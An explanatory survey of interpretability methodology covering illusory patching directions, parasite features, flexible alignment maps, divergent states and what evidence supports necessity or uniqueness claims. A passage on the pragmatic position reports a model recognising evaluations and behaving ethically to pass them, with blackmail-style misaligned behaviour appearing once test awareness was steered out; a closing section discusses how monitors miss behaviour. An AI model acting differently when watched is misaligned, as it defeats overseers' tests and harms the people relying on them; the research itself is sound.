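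They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons will vary with the signal passing between those components, and its output weights can write in almost any direction, so training only has to combine these two properties.

This may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit a fact at almost any layer. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL with an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the direction's null-space part, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore create a new route through a layer that doesn't store the fact.

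### Whether relying on the null space is a fault

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". A network's states naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and a faithful representation may include some of that variation. A direction is therefore not discredited just because it loses its effect when its null-space part is removed.

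The three-unit network supports this. Its output depends only on the hidden state's component along (0, 2, 1). The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. If the patch uses only the first part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that carries the signal fails the check.

However, Wu and colleagues did not rescale the remaining part to length 1, and this changes the result:

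| Direction | Full patch | Null-space part removed | Removed, then rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The check can't distinguish the two directions with either method, because the network has only one output and so what remains of any direction after removing its null-space part points along (0, 2, 1). In GPT-2, the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the check can distinguish directions there. But Wu and colleagues are right that relying on the null space is not a fault in itself. The whole-MLP patch and the random weights are better evidence that the direction in GPT-2 is misleading.

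They also argue that, because GPT-2 performs the task with over 90% accuracy, changing only 4.2% of its answers counts as finding nothing. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial when the two names are almost equally likely. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. In this experiment, though, the average logit difference was about 3.5, so the fall was substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with an effect this large would together reverse the answer.

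Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction only has to make the model return the donor's answer, and it may not work for any other pair. The name experiment avoids this problem because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

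The two sides agree on much of the evidence. Wu and colleagues also found that a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 worked well, with about 70% accuracy, while one in the MLP reached only 4%. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

The remaining dispute is partly about what a successful patch is supposed to explain. Patching along the MLP direction does change GPT-2's output, so someone who only wants to control the output can use it. But this does not support the claim that GPT-2 normally carries information about name position through that MLP.

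### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where a signal can't bypass the patch as it can bypass an MLP. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found misleading directions there too. They describe them in terms of two kinds of direction:

- **A discriminative direction** separates two classes of input. The state's component along it is above some threshold for one class and below the negative of that threshold for the other.
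- **A steering direction** controls the output. A high enough component along it produces one behaviour, and a low enough component produces the other.

A parasite feature links a direction that distinguishes between inputs to a direction that steers the output, although the model's own computation does not connect the two. Patching the feature turns a difference along the first direction into a change along the second.

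In one thought experiment, a language model chooses "is" after "The key next to the counter" and "are" after "The keys next to the counter". Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but does not connect its output to anything. The model behaves exactly as before, yet a patch can now make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural.

To see how, write the state as two made-up numbers, gender and number. Gender is −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. Number is −3 for singular and +3 for plural, and the model writes "are" when it is positive. "The man" is then (−1, −3) and "the woman" is (+1, −3). A linear map that need not be a rotation allows patches of the form:

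h_new = h_r + [r · (h_d − h_r)] w, with r · w = 1

The patch measures the difference between donor and receiver along r and adds that amount along w. If r = (1, 0), the patch measures only gender. With w = (1, 3), patching from "the woman" into "the man" gives a difference of 2 and adds (2, 6). The state becomes (+1, +3), and the model outputs "are". Patching from another singular masculine subject changes nothing, because the difference along r is zero.

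A rotation is more limited because r and w must be the same. It can raise the number value by at most half the gap between the neuron's two gender values, here from −3 to −2, so the verb stays singular. If the gender values had been −4 and +4, a rotation could have made the verb plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that parasites exist for both kinds of map when the two classes are far enough apart compared with the variation within each, though the condition is stricter for rotations.

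#### Gender and verb number in trained models

One experiment tested this in Pythia-1B by training maps to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. The maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 new pairs, with the residual stream patched at the subject. They had strong effects across layers, stronger than those of rotations alone.

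Two other models gave mixed results on whether the extra flexibility matters. At the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the patch multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a rotation did slightly better, at about 13 compared with 12 for the patch, so parasites are not confined to unusually flexible maps.

A strict test of causal abstraction would reject this algorithm without any patching, because the intact model writes "is" after "the woman". The experiment used a more lenient test, measuring only how much each patch changed the odds. Few researchers would propose that gender controls verb number, but the risk of accepting a wrong algorithm is greater when it is plausible and the model already gives the right answers.

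#### Carrying the one

Two-digit addition is an example. A natural algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a one, and adds any carry to the tens digits. If a model stores the carry as a variable, patching its value from "18 + 11", which has no carry, into "27 + 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations could not do this reliably in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible maps could. They worked best at layer 20, and they also worked on problems that Sutter, Yao and colleagues had not used in training. A researcher might reasonably have concluded that the model has a carry variable at that layer.

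Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of 10. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when there is a carry, so the success with 10 is weak evidence of a carry variable.

Second, they moved states to points throughout the two-dimensional space they had found with the map. The original states with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 along the other. When they did the same for ordinary subject-verb agreement, each original state already lay in the region for its own output.

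Third, deleting both dimensions lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The drop is slightly larger than in these controls, and other components may have compensated, but the model clearly doesn't depend on these two dimensions.

These results don't show that the model has no carry variable, since it could store one in a form that linear maps can't isolate.

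#### How parasites differ from the earlier illusion

In the earlier illusion, the steering part is dormant on ordinary inputs, but a parasite's steering direction can be one the model uses constantly, like the number direction in the thought experiment. Its discriminative direction doesn't have to lie in a null space either, since it may carry information the model uses for something else. The fault is in linking two unrelated signals, so Wu and colleagues' defence of the null space doesn't help here.

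The addition example is harder to distinguish from the earlier illusion. The original states all lay where the answer didn't change, and the model could add without either dimension, so there is little evidence that the steering direction is active during normal addition.

An intervention can succeed on new examples and still work by a route the model does not use. In another experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the model judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. On sentences made entirely from new nouns and adjectives, the patch made the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other.

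### How a flexible map can do the work itself

Maps that can bend the state space nonlinearly are even less restrictive. An earlier paper with the same first author, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proves that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm for a task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text prompts are.
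- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to assign places to the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every state identifies its prompt, a flexible enough map can recognise both prompts in a swap. If some state produces each answer, the map can then send the swap to a state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is then a lookup table, so its success provides no information about how the network computes the answer.

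The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained nonlinear maps and tested them on new examples of the name task. The algorithm stored whether the repeated name came first or second. The maps reached 100% accuracy even on Pythia models with random weights, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

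In the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. A high score with a linear map at least depended on something the model had learned.

Flexible maps can also remove evidence about where an algorithm's variables are. In a three-layer network trained on an equality task, linear maps did much worse at the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find earlier. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. However, even nonlinear maps stayed at about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copied the first input and used it later, probably because the maps were too small.

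Allowing only linear maps would not fully solve the problem, because some models appear to store information nonlinearly and linear maps can still find interventions that work by a route the model does not use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that a claim based on causal abstraction also needs an assumption about how the network encodes information.

### States that the model does not naturally produce

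Another approach is to check whether the patched state resembles any state the model produces in an ordinary run. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use "divergent" for states that fail this check, and they show that patching easily creates them.

Suppose all the natural states for some class lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. Enough swaps of this kind will produce a state outside almost any shape, except a box aligned with the coordinates.

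Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods: adding a difference between averages, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from one another.

Divergence caused by an intervention is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can do harm by activating a route the model does not otherwise use. It can also change behaviour in ways that the test prompts don't reveal. A divergence that would undermine a claim about the mechanism may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a patch changes the answer.

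A patch's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether it misleads. In the three-unit network, natural states have the form (x, 0, x). The misleading diagonal patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.4 from the nearest natural state, while the legitimate patch to the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 away. The legitimate patch is farther away only because the first unit no longer matches the third, and the first unit has no effect on the output.

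As a remedy, Grant and colleagues train the map with an added penalty, the Counterfactual Latent loss, which favours maps whose patched states stay close to natural ones. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model with the method from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions to swap. The penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less accurate. A second version penalises divergence only in the dimensions that affect behaviour, so it should ignore harmless differences like the one in the three-unit network. On artificial tasks, this version improved performance on inputs unlike those used in training. Grant and colleagues present both versions as a first step.

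An intervention that works by a route the model does not use can pass even a perfect check for divergence from the model's natural states. In the thought experiment, patching from "the woman" into "the man" produced the state (+1, +3). The model would naturally produce this exact state for "the women", so comparing it with all of the model's natural states would reveal nothing unusual. A comparison restricted to singular subjects could catch the problem, but the researcher would first have to suspect that the patch was changing the subject's number.

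## What evidence would support necessity or uniqueness

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should first decide whether they want to claim control, necessity or uniqueness, and then work out what evidence would settle that claim. They take their framework from causal inference, the study of how to infer cause and effect from data.

### Pearl's ladder

Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels, usually drawn as the rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with refusal:

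- **Association.** Do certain internal states tend to accompany refusal? A researcher can answer this by recording states and training a probe on them.
- **Intervention.** Does changing the state change how often the model refuses? Patching or steering over a set of prompts answers this.
- **Counterfactual.** On this particular prompt, where a jailbreak made the model comply, would a different state have made it refuse?

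Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't settle a question on a higher one. A probe may predict refusal only because some earlier concept affects both the probed state and the answer. Similarly, an average effect doesn't show how individual cases changed. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, and after an ablation it still refuses 50. The ablation may have changed nothing, or it may have reversed all 100 answers.

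Joshi and colleagues compare the quantity a claim is about with the quantity the experiment identifies. The two can differ because the evidence comes from too low a rung of the causal ladder, or because it comes from the right rung but fits several answers.

In one of their case studies, a researcher intervenes on a set of components S, sees the behaviour change, and calls S "the mechanism". The experiment has identified only a difference between two averages over prompts x:

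average of P(y given x, with S set to a chosen value) ≠ average of P(y given x)

This is even weaker than sufficiency, since a patch that merely damaged the model would also satisfy it. Necessity is a claim about a particular prompt x_0:

output on x_0 with S set to zero ≠ output on x_0

The experiment shows only that at least one set S has the effect. Uniqueness requires that exactly one does, with sets the researcher has declared equivalent counted as one.

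### How often wording goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims, assigning a rung to the method behind each claim and a rung to its wording. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 99 of the 185 claims they could score, or 53.5% (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). Most of these gaps were one rung wide, typically a patching result described with "encodes" or "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the mismatch.

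The exact figure deserves little weight. Language models did all the annotation, and people checked only part of it. When seven models annotated the same claims with a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Claude Opus 4.5, the model used for the headline figure, had a rate of 42% in this comparison.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.56 for the rung of the wording, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance, and 0.11, close to chance, for the annotators' confidence in their own judgements. The main annotator was less confident about larger gaps, but with so little agreement on confidence, this is almost no evidence that those cases are harder to judge.

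The definitions also conflict. The audit's codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, while Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts it on the bottom. A probing study that reports "the model encodes plurality" therefore has a two-rung gap by the codebook and none by the checklist. The codebook's example of a necessity test, "No alternative achieves same behaviour", is a uniqueness claim. When Joshi and colleagues discounted gaps that rested only on conventional verbs or the word "the", the rate fell to 47%. Loose wording is clearly common, but the audit can't establish its exact frequency.

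In a second audit, of 30 papers, Lin and Liu found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed such a section in the body of a paper. Lin and Liu's proposed remedy, which doesn't depend on the count, is for authors to list their assumptions and, for each one, either test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or describe a finding that would count against it.

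### Whether necessity needs counterfactual evidence

Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim, and they consider such claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the unobserved background factors from what actually happened.
2. **Action.** Change the supposed cause.
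3. **Prediction.** Work out the result with the background factors unchanged.

A language model has no unobserved background factors. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a neural network as a deterministic causal model, in which the input and the intervention fix every activation and the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats transformers the same way. Abduction then means keeping the prompt and the weights, action means overwriting the site, and prediction means running the remaining layers. If the model samples its words, the experimenter must also reuse the same random numbers.

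Aaron Mueller, the second author of the paper by Joshi and colleagues, had already noted in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that counterfactuals are "easy to obtain" in neural networks because researchers have complete control over the computation.

In the example with 100 prompts, an experimenter can therefore compare the two runs of each prompt and see which answers changed. If the ablation stopped 40 of the 50 original refusals, the probability of necessity on those prompts is 0.8. This comparison can establish necessity on a tested prompt, but Joshi and colleagues are right that the answer depends on what the experimenter holds fixed, and the results don't establish necessity on other prompts.

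### Choosing what to remove and what to hold fixed

The necessity formula above sets S to zero, which Mueller considers unprincipled unless zero is the component's normal resting value. Setting S to its average can also fail, because the average may be a state that never occurs. For example, if the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their average is at the centre.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, replaces components' values with those they would take on another input. The choice of that input partly defines the task. If the other prompt in the "Mary" and "John" task contains a random name, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, not whether it can tell Mary from John. A value from a prompt with a different answer also introduces that answer, which may stop the original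 behaviour even if the model could have produced it without the component.

In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) shifts the input until the chosen neurons become inactive, without overwriting anything in the network. Every state along the way is therefore one that the network can produce. But changing the input also changes other neurons directly. In a small hand-built classifier, Bleher found links in both directions between first-layer and second-layer neurons. A second-layer neuron can't affect a first-layer one, so some of these links must come from the neurons' shared dependence on the input. The method therefore doesn't isolate what the output needs from the chosen neurons.

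The experimenter must also decide whether to let other components respond to the removal. If they can respond, the experiment shows whether the model would still have behaved the same way without the site. Holding them at their original values instead shows how much the site contributed to the original run. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the ablated heads looked slightly harmful by the first measure and clearly helpful by the second, so a report should give both.

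Necessity also doesn't carry over along a chain of causes. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking saved the hiker, and the boulder caused the ducking, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. The same thing happens in the two-route network when the threshold is 2. The behaviour depends on h, and h depends on a1, but zeroing a1 on input A leaves the behaviour on. Showing that a late state is necessary for the behaviour, and that some head writes to that state, therefore doesn't show that the head is necessary.

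For such inferences to be safe, it is not enough that the chain passes through a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream. The head must also be able to change the bottleneck enough to affect the behaviour. Mueller suggests that a bottleneck may make these inferences safe, but h is a bottleneck and the inference still fails.

### Four claims and how to test them

Each claim in the table needs its own experiment, and each has a result that would refute it.

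| Claim | Supporting experiment | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| The site controls the output here | Set the site to donor values in runs without the behaviour, and compare with values from unrelated prompts | The output doesn't change, or unrelated values have the same effect |
| The site carries the content | Patch from donors that differ only in that content, use new prompts, and test for unused routes | The output follows some other difference between the donors, or the patch works only by an unused route |
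| The model needs the site | Remove the site's contribution in runs with the behaviour, and check that the information is gone | The behaviour continues after a complete removal |
| The site is the only one in class C | Run the same test on every member of C, with equally good interventions | Another member of C passes |

"Here" in the first row means on the tested prompts and by the chosen measure. The same limit applies to the other rows unless the researcher has tested more widely.

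The choice of controls matters most when testing necessity. Some components help the model produce fluent text of any kind, so removing them lowers almost any score. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the chosen components with others of similar general importance instead of random ones. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, for example, had a much larger effect than random ones, but there was no sign that they carried the answer.

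Other components may compensate when one is removed, so Mueller recommends removing components in combination, and also activating them in runs where they are normally inactive. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had found a large language model in which several active components were each sufficient alone to produce a behaviour, and that their effects usually add up instead.

### Why uniqueness needs a class and a search

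A uniqueness claim covers every member of its stated class, so the researcher has to test them all. The choice of class determines whether this is practical. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, and a researcher can test every one. Testing all 523,776 pairs of heads is harder but possible for a small model. There are about 6 × 10³⁴ sets of 16 heads, which is too many to test.

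Testing a random sample of heads can provide good evidence that working heads are rare, but it is poor evidence that there is only one. Suppose an experimenter tests 100 of a model's 1,024 heads at random and none of them works. If 28 heads in the model did work, the sample would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

The tests must also be equally good at every site. Randomly chosen heads looked useless for controlling truthfulness until Wang and Veitch optimized the edit at each location.

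Uniqueness is even harder to establish for directions, because there are infinitely many. A researcher can add a rule that selects one, such as the shortest vector that works, or can treat a group of directions as equivalent. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the right grouping depends on the purpose. Steering may require identifying only the subspace that contains a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge may require identifying individual directions within it. If the evidence identifies a unique subspace but not its axes, the researcher has no basis for giving each axis its own meaning.

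A uniqueness claim should also include the settings of the analysis. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, the most common statement about the circuit came from only 41% of the combinations of settings that produced one.

### What an invented finding would permit

Suppose a researcher studies a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, using receiver prompts like "The currency of India is the" and donor prompts like "The currency of Japan is the". The researcher copies the output of one head in layer 29 at the last token from the donor run into the receiver run. The model then outputs the donor country's currency in 160 of 200 pairs, compared with 2 of 200 when the copied output comes from an unrelated prompt.

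To find out what the head carries, the researcher uses donor prompts such as "The capital of Japan is". If the head carries the country, later layers should combine it with the receiver's question and produce "yen". If it carries the answer, the model should output "Tokyo". The model outputs the donor's capital in 150 of 200 pairs.

The researcher then tests necessity. The unaltered model answers 190 of the receiver prompts correctly. When the researcher replaces the head's output with its average over many currency prompts, 171 of those answers remain correct. With the other heads held at their original values, only 95 do. (The original patch displaced at least 150 correct answers, but it also supplied a rival currency, so it doesn't show that the model needs the head.)

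Finally, the researcher runs the currency patch on each of the 160 heads in the last five layers and counts a head as successful if it switches at least half of the pairs. A second head, in layer 31, switches 124 pairs.

| Result | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| The patch switches 160 of 200 answers | "Replacing this head's output is enough to switch the answer on most of the tested pairs." |
| Capital donors usually produce the capital | "On these two kinds of question, the head's output carries the answer and not only the country." |
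| 171 of 190 answers survive removal | "The model can usually answer these prompts without this head." |
| 95 of 190 survive when other heads can't respond | "The head contributes to many of these answers, and other heads often compensate for its removal." |
| A second head also passes | "At least two heads in the last five layers can each switch most of the answers." |

If no second head had passed, the researcher could have claimed that this was the only single head in the last five layers that switches at least half of the tested pairs. Earlier heads, MLPs or combinations of heads might still do the same. None of the results supports the claim that the researcher has found where the model stores currencies.

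### The pragmatic position

Much of this work may be unnecessary if the aim is a useful tool. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues argue that researchers should measure progress by success on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a goal involving future models. They also think a near-complete account of a network is far out of reach, partly because self-repair makes causal interventions hard to interpret.

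Nanda and colleagues' main example is a 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding can be enough, because the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model.

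Joshi and colleagues argue that a method's success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite edits that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased, and steering vectors and probes that become unreliable on new kinds of input.

The Sonnet example partly supports this reply. According to Google DeepMind, many steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but didn't make it blackmail anyone. The vectors were interchangeable in suppressing these mentions but not in their effect on blackmail, so the suppression couldn't show which of them, if any, removed the awareness itself. The 8% might also include side effects of the vector, which Nanda and colleagues regard as a central difficulty in such work. The vector clearly changed the model's behaviour,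 but using the 8% to estimate how the model would behave outside a test requires a further argument about what the vector removed.

Both sides also cite the finding that probes built on sparse autoencoder features generalised less well than researchers had hoped. Joshi and colleagues blame a failure of identification, because the training data didn't determine which features should carry over to new data. Nanda and colleagues emphasise that they found the weakness by using proxy tasks, having learned little about whether the method was useful from months of work on other metrics.

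The two explanations are compatible, and neither removes the need to test on new inputs. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether their framework predicts such failures in advance. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. A proxy task can show that a method works on the cases it includes, but a researcher who wants to rely on the method elsewhere has to ask what else could have produced the same score.

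### When sufficiency is enough

The evidence required depends on the purpose. For steering an output that someone can check, sufficiency on similar inputs is usually enough. In the two-route network, with its threshold at 2, a user can switch the behaviour on by setting a1 to 3. This works on inputs A and B, and it doesn't matter that setting a2 to 3 would also work. Setting a1 to 3 would fail on a new input with a2 = −2, where h would be only 1, but the user would see that the behaviour hadn't appeared.

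Monitoring instead requires that the behaviour never occur without the signal, whether or not the signal causes it. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a1 exceeds 2. On an input that sets (a1, a2) to (0, 3), h is 3 and the behaviour occurs, but the alarm doesn't sound. Successful patches of a1 don't reveal this failure. Necessity tests on varied prompts and direct checks for missed cases are therefore more relevant to monitoring than sufficiency tests.

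A monitor on h would catch every case in this network. In a language model, the equivalent is the whole state just before the output, which determines the next token. Reading that state gives little more warning than reading the text.

Guaranteeing that a behaviour is gone requires the most evidence. Zeroing a1 leaves the behaviour on for input A, because a2 is still active. A developer who removes a site from a language model has to rule out every other route to the behaviour, including routes that are inactive on the test prompts. The developer can test for these routes by trying to bring the behaviour back with new prompts or a little further training. One success refutes the guarantee, but a failed search supports it only for the kinds of prompts and training tried.
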